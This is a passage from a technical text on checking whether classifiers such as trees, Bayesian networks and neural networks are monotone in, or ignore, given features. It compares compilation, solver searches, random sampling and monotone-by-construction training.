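The method's running time is not polynomial in the length of the input, because one more digit in every weight makes W about ten times larger. It therefore does not contradict the hardness result, whose difficult cases need weights with many digits. Whether we choose an exact test or a fast one often depends on how much we are willing to round the weights.

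A random forest in which every tree tests only one feature is a linear classifier with integer weights, because each feature's weight is the number of trees that vote with it minus the number that vote against it. W cannot exceed the number of trees, so both checks take polynomial time. Boosted trees that test one feature each can have arbitrary weights, so checking irrelevance remains hard for them.

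### One decision compared with all of them

Bassan and colleagues compare questions about one decision with the same questions about the whole classifier. The table shows their results for perceptrons and multilayer perceptrons, and the corresponding results for decision trees.

| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the feature irrelevant to this decision? | polynomial | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
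| Is it irrelevant to the classifier? | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Does changing it alone reverse this decision? | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Does changing it alone reverse every decision? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Do k features suffice to fix this decision? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Do k features suffice to fix every decision? | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

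Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ are the counterparts of NP and coNP for a program that can answer any NP question in a single step. Most researchers believe that the hardest problems in these classes are harder than any in NP or coNP. If so, it is harder to show that a feature is irrelevant to a multilayer perceptron's decision about one applicant than to show that it is irrelevant to the classifier as a whole. Testing irrelevance to the classifier takes one search for a pair of instances. Irrelevance to one decision depends on all of that decision's PI-explanations, and even checking that a set of features fixes the decision is coNP-complete.

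The last two rows of the table have a similar explanation. A single decision can have very many minimal sufficient sets. If a classifier with n features is positive whenever at least half of them are 1, the instance with every feature at 1 has on the order of 2ⁿ/√n minimal sufficient sets. But Bassan and colleagues prove that every classifier has exactly one minimal set of features that fixes all its decisions. This set contains exactly the relevant features, so n irrelevance tests are enough to find it.

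Perceptrons reverse this pattern. To check whether a set of features fixes one decision, we only need to set the remaining features to the values that count most strongly against that decision and see whether it stays the same. To check whether the set fixes every decision, we would have to repeat this for every assignment to the features in the set. It is also easy to check whether changing a feature always reverses a perceptron's decision. If the change reverses the decision when the other features have their lowest possible total and when they have their highest, it does so for every total in between. Checking whether a feature is irrelevant is hard because the answer depends on which totals in between can occur.

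Bassan and colleagues also conclude that, for decision trees, it is harder to establish that a feature is irrelevant to one decision than to the whole classifier. They base this on a hardness result for FBDDs. For trees, however, the algorithm of Capdevielle and Cifuentes answers the question about one decision in quadratic time, so both questions can be answered in polynomial time. The difference in difficulty does exist for FBDDs with merged branches, if we accept the randomised test for the whole classifier.

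They also observe that checking whether a feature is irrelevant is coNP-complete for a single neuron, just as it is for a network with hidden layers. However, dynamic programming makes the check easy for a single neuron with small integer weights, while the check remains hard for a network with one hidden layer even when its weights are limited to −1, 0 and 1. We can also usually read monotonicity from the weights of a single neuron, but not from those of a network.

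### Bayesian networks

A neural network can classify an instance with a few sums, but a general Bayesian network must compute a probability, which is hard. Deciding whether a probability exceeds a threshold is a typical problem in the class PP. Testing monotonicity requires a search over instances, and each step may involve such a computation. Van der Gaag and colleagues prove that this test is coNPᴾᴾ-complete for Bayesian networks, which means coNP-complete for a program that can answer any PP question in a single step. The result holds for the network's most likely output as well as for its probabilities.

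Van der Gaag and colleagues show that checking monotonicity is coNP-complete even in polytrees, which are networks with at most one path between any two variables. Computing a probability in a polytree takes polynomial time, but checking monotonicity still requires a search over instances.

Their proof follows the same pattern as "α and x̄". It starts from a network in which it is hard to decide whether some assignment m to the observable variables makes the probability of an event e greater than p, where p is at most 1/2. They add three binary variables:

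- A is always 1 if e occurs, and is 1 with probability (1/2 − p)/(1 − p) if it does not.
- B is a new observable feature that is independent of the original network.
- C is the output, which is 1 exactly when A = 1 and B = 0.

Let q be the probability of e given m. When B is 0, the probability that C is 1 equals

q + (1 − q) × (1/2 − p)/(1 − p),

which exceeds 1/2 exactly when q exceeds p. With p = 0.3, for example, q = 0.4 gives 0.571 and q = 0.2 gives 0.429. When B is 1, the output is always 0. Raising B therefore turns a positive decision negative exactly when some assignment makes e more likely than p.

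The violation involves only B, so testing even one feature is this hard. Testing irrelevance is at least as hard, because in the same network B is irrelevant exactly when no such assignment exists.

Examining only a few features can make the check manageable. In a later study, van der Gaag and colleagues selected five signs of disease, including fever and skin haemorrhages, from a 42-variable network for diagnosing classical swine fever. Five binary signs have 32 combinations, and 80 pairs of combinations differ in just one sign, so they could compute and compare all the probabilities. They showed the few violations they found to two veterinarians who had not helped build the network. The veterinarians' answers confirmed that the network should have been monotone in these signs and that the violations came from faults in the model.

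This method left the other signs unobserved, so its results apply to pigs for which a vet records only those five. The same comparison for 20 binary signs would require more than a million probabilities and about ten million pairs. For larger sets of features, van der Gaag and colleagues had earlier proposed an approximate algorithm. It is always right when it reports that a network's probabilities are monotone, but it may stop without an answer. Running it longer makes an answer more likely.

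### Paying the cost once

Compilation cannot remove this hardness. Suppose a compiler could turn every random forest into a reduced OBDD in polynomial time. We could then encode any CNF formula α as a forest for "α and x", compile it and scan the diagram for x. This would decide satisfiability in polynomial time, so no such compiler exists unless P = NP. The same argument applies to the other hard families and to every compiled form on which either check is fast.

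For some classifiers, the only difficulty is the time compilation takes. If α is unsatisfiable, the reduced OBDD for "α and x" is a single sink marked 0, the smallest possible diagram. But a compiler that always produced it quickly could be used to identify every unsatisfiable formula quickly. Other classifiers, such as the functions of Beame and Liew, have no small OBDD or SDD, so even unlimited computing time would not produce one.

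A direct test has to solve a hard problem for each feature, and possibly a new one for each decision we want to explain. A compiler does the hard work once, and every later check runs in polynomial time on the diagram. Shih's compilation of the tcc4e network, which has 38 features, took about 25 hours. Testing every feature for monotonicity and irrelevance takes 76 checks, so compilation took about 20 minutes per check. If direct tests took less than that on average, compiling would have been slower for these checks alone, though the diagram could still be useful for explaining individual decisions.

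One compilation can serve many checks, but only until someone retrains the classifier or changes its threshold. Some questions are also easy to answer on the original model, so they don't require compilation. For example, we can check whether a naive Bayes classifier ever penalises a good GPA by comparing the two multipliers for that feature, whereas compiling the classifier may take exponential time.

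## Can solvers or sampling replace compilation?

Some classifiers are too large to compile, and a user with a single question may not need a whole diagram. The alternatives are to search for a violation with a solver, test random pairs of instances, or train a model that cannot violate the property.

### Searching for a forbidden pair

A violation of monotonicity is a pair of instances, so we can write down the conditions the pair must meet and let a solver search for it. This two-copy encoding contains the classifier twice, with inputs x and x′. To test feature i, we require that

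- xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every other feature j,
- xᵢ = 0 and x′ᵢ = 1,
- f(x) = 1 and f(x′) = 0.

Any solution is a counterexample to monotonicity. If the solver proves that the formula has no solution, the classifier is monotone in feature i over all instances. To test irrelevance, we replace the last condition with f(x) ≠ f(x′).

When we test A on the lender's function, (A and B) or (Ā and C), the copies reduce to C (for A = 0) and B (for A = 1). The solver returns B = 0 and C = 1, the same counterexample we read from the diagram. When we test B, the copies reduce to "Ā and C" (for B = 0) and "A or C" (for B = 1). Any assignment that satisfies "Ā and C" has C = 1, so it also satisfies "A or C". The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, which proves that the function is monotone in B.

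The encoding is easy to adapt. If we require only xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ for every feature, one query tests monotonicity in all features. If only some instances can occur, we add that constraint to both copies. For a one-hot variable or a group of protected features, we let all the relevant bits differ at once. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* describes such a query for fairness, which looks for two instances that differ only in protected attributes or a proxy and receive different labels. Intermediate variables need no special treatment, because each copy has its own set and the features determine their values.

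### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is awkward to encode directly because each copy of it would have to compute a probability. In *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks*, Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024) first compile the network into a decision diagram with multi-valued features, using the 2019 compiler of Shih, Choi and Darwiche. They then translate the diagram into a CNF formula and pass it to a SAT solver.

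Their feature-monotonicity query fixes some of the other features and uses three copies of the classifier, each with a higher value of the tested feature than the last. The solver searches for a case where the decision changes and then changes back, in either direction. If there is none, the decision changes at most once as the feature rises.

This property differs from monotonicity over all instances. The result covers only instances that match the fixed values. The query also accepts a change in either direction, so a classifier that approves poor applicants and rejects rich ones would pass. The direction can vary from one applicant to another, which makes the property weaker than unateness. A binary feature always passes because it does not have three different values.

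The algorithm as printed also does not require the features outside the fixed set to have the same values in all three copies, so the solver could combine the decisions for three different applicants and report a violation. A pass is still valid, because the solver found no violation even without this requirement. Anyone using the method should check that the program makes these values match before trusting a failure.

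Stepka and colleagues measured running times on five networks. They averaged the query times over 20 queries, half testing monotonicity and half testing if-then rules.

| Network | Variables | Diagram nodes | Clauses | Compile time (s) | Time per query (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| admission | 3 | 3 | 50 | 2.0 | 0.0003 |
| asia | 8 | 3 | 50 | 2.0 | 0.0003 |
| child | 20 | 41 | 1,236 | 4.5 | 0.018 |
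| alarm | 37 | 142 | 4,316 | 220 | 6.6 |
| win95pts | 76 | 260 | 6,257 | 280 | 3.4 |

The solver does not replace compilation here, and it may not speed up the checks. We could answer the same monotonicity query without the solver by following three conditioned copies of the diagram at once. For the alarm network, that means at most 142³ (about 2.9 million) combinations of nodes for each choice of three values, which takes a computer seconds or less. The formula is more useful when we want to add conditions or combine the classifier with a logical description of a larger system.

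One case study used ten networks trained on about 7,000 credit records with 11 features. One query fixed five features to describe an applicant with high net worth, no debt, a medium-income profession, and good work and payment histories. It then tested whether the decision could change more than once as the applicant's assets rose. Seven networks passed and three failed. One of the three that failed satisfied seven of 11 expert rules, the most of any network, while five of those that passed satisfied none. Since every rule requires a positive decision, a network that rejected every applicant would break all 11 rules and still pass the monotonicity query.

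### Tree ensembles

Solvers can work directly on boosted trees. In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) call a model sensitive to a set of features if changing only those features can change its decision. For a single feature, sensitivity is the opposite of irrelevance.

The encoding gives each numeric feature one bit per threshold that appears in the trees. Other bits record which nodes each copy visits, and exactly one leaf per tree is active. The values of the active leaves add up to the log-odds of the positive class, so the requirement on each decision becomes a linear inequality over 0/1 variables, called a pseudo-Boolean constraint. Solvers for these constraints handle weighted sums well.

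In their experiments, Ahmad and colleagues counted a change of decision only if the probability was at least 0.65 in one copy and at most 0.35 in the other. Passing this test therefore doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. The test can miss a feature that changes an applicant's decision by moving the probability from 0.45 to 0.55. The encoding also rounds the leaf values, always in the direction that makes a solution easier to find, so an unsatisfiable result still proves that no such pair exists. A reported pair may fall slightly short of the required gap, but with the precision they used, its two decisions still differ.

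The table gives times for testing one feature of some of their larger models, with a limit of one hour.

| Model | Trees | Depth | Features | Fastest (s) | Slowest (s) | Average (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cod-rna | 80 | 4 | 8 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 8.3 |
| Binary MNIST | 50 | 6 | 784 | 14.6 | 15.3 | 14.9 |
| Synthetic 5 | 200 | 6 | 10 | 4.4 | 124.5 | 16.5 |
| IJCNN | 60 | 8 | 23 | 16 | over 3,600 | 330.7 |
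| Higgs | 100 | 8 | 28 | 130 | over 3,600 | 1,188 |

Depth seems to matter more than the number of trees or features, because only the two models of depth 8 reached the limit. An older encoding for general-purpose solvers took 106 seconds on Cod-rna and timed out on the other four.

*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) switches to mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises over linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. They tested 1,290 combinations of model, feature and confidence gap, on models with 4 to 800 trees and depths of 4 to 8. Their program finished each test within an hour on one processor core, while the 2025 program timed out on 205. On models with more than two classes, their program finished all 538 tests, while an older encoding timed out on 256. Letting up to five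 features change together made the tests faster, because the solver had fewer shared features to search over.

These tests also require a confidence gap, and their solver, Gurobi, uses floating-point arithmetic with small tolerances, so "no solution" is not quite a mathematical proof. The same encoding could test monotonicity if we also required the tested feature to have the lower value in the positive copy.

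A solver's search does not favour realistic instances. In one pair found for a classifier of handwritten digits, both images were meaningless blobs. Varshney and colleagues therefore steer the search towards common feature values and exclude regions that contain no data. Together, these changes reduced the average distance between a counterexample and the nearest data point from 0.57 to 0.17. However, when regions are excluded, a pass applies only to the remaining instances.

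### Neural networks

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* applies mixed-integer programming to piecewise-linear networks, such as ReLU networks, whose neurons output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which neurons are active, the network has a fixed slope in each feature. A solver can look for a pattern of active neurons that some input produces and for which the slope in a given feature is negative. If there is none, the network is monotone in that feature. The method penalises violations during training and raises the penalty until the network passes.

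*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking monotonicity is as hard as certifying robustness, the more widely studied question of whether small changes to an input can change the output. We can join two copies of a network, add a few threshold neurons that detect a violation, and pass the combined network to an existing robustness solver. For networks with sigmoid neurons, the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a polynomial statement holds for all real numbers. This explains why exact monotonicity checkers are limited to piecewise-linear networks.

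Faster verifiers do not compute outputs exactly. They calculate a range that certainly contains the difference between the two copies at each neuron, layer by layer. If the range at the output excludes a violation, the property holds, but a range that is too wide produces a false alarm. Take the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level. If x increases by d, each neuron's output rises by between 0 and d. Treating the neurons separately, the verifier concludes only that f changes by between −d and d, so it cannot rule out a fall. If it considers inputs below and above 1 separately, the false alarm disappears. Below 1, only the first term can change. Above 1, both terms rise by d and cancel.

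Splitting a problem in this way until the ranges are tight enough is called branch and bound. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split on the sign of the difference between the two copies at a neuron. This solved more of 817 problems from aircraft collision avoidance and image recognition than splitting on individual neurons. The method can still fail to give an answer. All 817 problems concern robustness, so they do not show how large a network we could check for monotonicity.

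### One question, many questions and counting

For a single question, a solver has a clear advantage because it can stop at the first violation, or prove there are none without representing the whole decision function. Boosted models with 800 trees are far larger than the forests that Ji and Darwiche compiled, some of which were already difficult to compile with nine trees.

The advantage shrinks as the number of questions grows. At the average time for the Higgs model, testing all 28 features takes more than nine hours, and some of the tests end without an answer. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* points out that neural network verifiers usually solve each query from scratch, and proposes reusing combinations of neuron states that earlier queries ruled out. This saves some work, but each new query still requires a search, whereas every further check on an OBDD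 takes polynomial time.

Compilation has an even greater advantage for counting violations. A solver can list violations by excluding each one it finds and searching again, but this is impractical if there are millions. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, note that most exact counting programs compile the formula. Their program divides the problem into parts, builds decision diagrams with numbers at the sinks, and combines the overlapping counts into an estimate with a guaranteed error and confidence. They tested it on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6 and report that it was about ten times faster than the alternatives.

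It counts regions of the input space where every tree's output is constant. A region covering a $100 range of incomes counts as much as one covering a $50,000 range, so the result is not a proportion of applicants.

### Random pairs

If we can run a classifier, we can sample it. To test a feature, we draw random values for the other features, run the classifier with the feature at 0 and at 1, and compare the decisions. Suppose the feature changes the decision in a fraction q of contexts. The probability that m random pairs all miss it is (1 − q)ᵐ, so to detect it with 95% probability we need

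m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q), or about 3/q when q is small.

For the entrance exam in the admissions classifier, q is 1/4 and 11 pairs are enough. Detecting a feature that matters in one of 2²⁰ contexts takes about 3.1 million random pairs. If the classifier has only 21 binary features, testing all 2²⁰ contexts takes a third as many pairs and gives an exact answer. With 41 features, detecting an effect in a single context would take about 3.3 trillion random pairs.

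A violation found by sampling is as conclusive as one found by a solver, but a sample without violations only limits how common they can be. If 10,000 random pairs contain none, we can be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than about 0.03% of contexts. Sampling can prove that a feature is irrelevant only if it covers every context.

Sampling works well for effects that are rare but not extremely rare. Within six pixels of an image of a 0, Shih's 256-input network classifies about 0.005% of images as an 8. About 55,000 random images from this region would be enough to find one with 95% probability. This is much easier than compiling the region, though the compiled diagram gives the exact number of such images.

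We can also start from real records and change one feature in each. The fraction of records whose classification changes estimates what share of actual applicants the feature affects, and we don't need to model how their features are correlated. We still have to check that the altered records describe possible applicants.

### Property testing

Property testing studies what we can learn about a function from a small number of queries, each of which runs the function on one instance. A function is ε-far from monotone if we would have to change its output on at least a fraction ε of all instances to make it monotone. A tester must accept monotone functions and reject functions that are ε-far from monotone, each with probability at least 2/3. If a function is not monotone but is less than ε-far, the tester may give either answer.

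The lender's function is 1/8-far from monotone because changing one of its eight decisions, the one for A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1, to negative gives "B and (A or C)", which is monotone. A classifier with only one violating pair among a million instances is so close to monotone that a tester may accept it.

The simplest tester picks random pairs that differ in one randomly chosen feature. If the function is ε-far from monotone, at least a fraction ε/n of such pairs are violations (a classical result), so testing about 3n/ε pairs finds one with 95% probability. For 24 features and ε = 0.01, that is 7,200 pairs, whereas an exact check of the TryKinematics classifier covers 201 million.

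More sophisticated testers need roughly √n queries for a fixed ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n¹ᐟ² queries*, prove that this is nearly optimal. For any constant c > 0, a tester needs at least on the order of n¹ᐟ²⁻ᶜ queries, even if it can choose each query based on earlier answers and may err in both directions. The previous lower bound was about n¹ᐟ³.

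The usual definition of distance is not very useful for classifiers that rarely give a positive decision. If a fraud detector flags 0.1% of instances, changing those decisions to negative makes it constant and therefore monotone, so it can never be 1%-far from monotone. *Relative-error monotonicity testing* (2024) instead measures distance relative to the number of positive instances, N. Its lower bound for a fixed relative distance is about (log N)²ᐟ³ queries, again ignoring smaller factors.

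The corresponding test for irrelevance checks whether a function depends on at most k of its features. A tester can divide the features into random groups, give one group new random values, and observe whether the decision changes. If it does, the function depends on some feature in that group. Finding more than k such groups proves that the function depends on more than k features. For a fixed ε, the best testers need on the order of k log k queries, however many features there are.

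Such a test does not show whether one chosen feature is irrelevant, but we can test for this with random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. To make the function ignore the feature, we must change one decision in every pair where the two decisions differ, so the function's distance from one that ignores the feature is half the feature's influence. If this distance is at least ε, about 1.5/ε random pairs detect the influence with 95% probability. With ε = 0.01, 150 pairs are enough for a classifier of any size, but they may miss an influence below 2%.

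### Models that are monotone by construction

We can avoid searching for violations by restricting the model before training. If a neural network has only nonnegative weights and nondecreasing activation functions, raising a feature cannot lower any neuron in the first layer, and therefore cannot lower any later neuron or the network's output. If only some features need to be monotone, the first-layer weights of the others can have any sign. A feature that should count against an applicant gets first-layer weights of zero or less.

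In a decision tree with numbers at its leaves, the training program can set a bound at each split on income. Every leaf on the low-income side must be at or below the bound, and every leaf on the high-income side at or above it. If raising only income leads to a different leaf, the old and new paths separate at a split on income, so the new leaf cannot have a lower value. A sum of such trees is also monotone, so the guarantee extends to boosted trees.

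These restrictions can exclude useful monotone functions. A ReLU network with only nonnegative weights can compute only convex functions, whose slope never decreases, so it cannot represent ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is monotone but levels off. Other activation functions avoid this limit. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* instead leaves the weights free and checks the trained network, and reports better accuracy than earlier methods.

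The loss of accuracy depends on the task. *SMiLE* (2025) presents a training method that enforces monotonicity and other properties with a guarantee. One of its experiments uses nine synthetic tasks of the form

y = x + α sin(ωx).

The slope is 1 + αω cos(ωx), which becomes negative for some x whenever αω exceeds 1. The nine tasks combine α values of 2, 3 and 4 with ω values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and αω exceeds 1 in eight of them. No monotone model can fit any of those eight functions exactly over a full cycle. If the true relationship is monotone and the violations come from noise in the data, requiring monotonicity may not reduce accuracy.

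Once the constraints are in place, we don't need to search for violations in the constrained features. We only have to confirm that the final weights or leaf values obey the constraints. Since the score is monotone, the decisions are also monotone at every threshold.

The guarantee applies to the features as the model receives them. Suppose a lender gives the model an applicant's income and a debt-to-income ratio calculated from it. A higher income then also lowers the ratio. To ensure that earning more never hurts an applicant with debts, the score must not fall when income rises and must not rise when the ratio rises.

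### Comparing the four routes

| Route | What a pass establishes | Scale | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | The property holds on every instance | Tens of features for general Bayesian networks; 256 inputs for small image networks | One diagram serves all checks, counts and explanations until the classifier or its threshold changes |
| Solver | The property holds on every instance, subject to any confidence gap or numerical tolerance | Boosted models with up to 800 trees | Usually one search per question |
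| Sampling | Violations are probably rare | Any classifier we can run | Stored scores can serve several thresholds, but each feature needs its own pairs |
| Construction | The classifier is monotone in the constrained features, at every threshold | Any model we can train under the constraints | The guarantee survives retraining under the same constraints |

For an existing model, it makes sense to start by testing a few thousand random pairs, which takes very little compute and can reveal common violations before anyone spends hours on a solver or compiler. If the sample contains no violations, a solver can look for rarer ones. If the solver finds one, we would still need a diagram or an approximate counter to learn how many contexts are affected.
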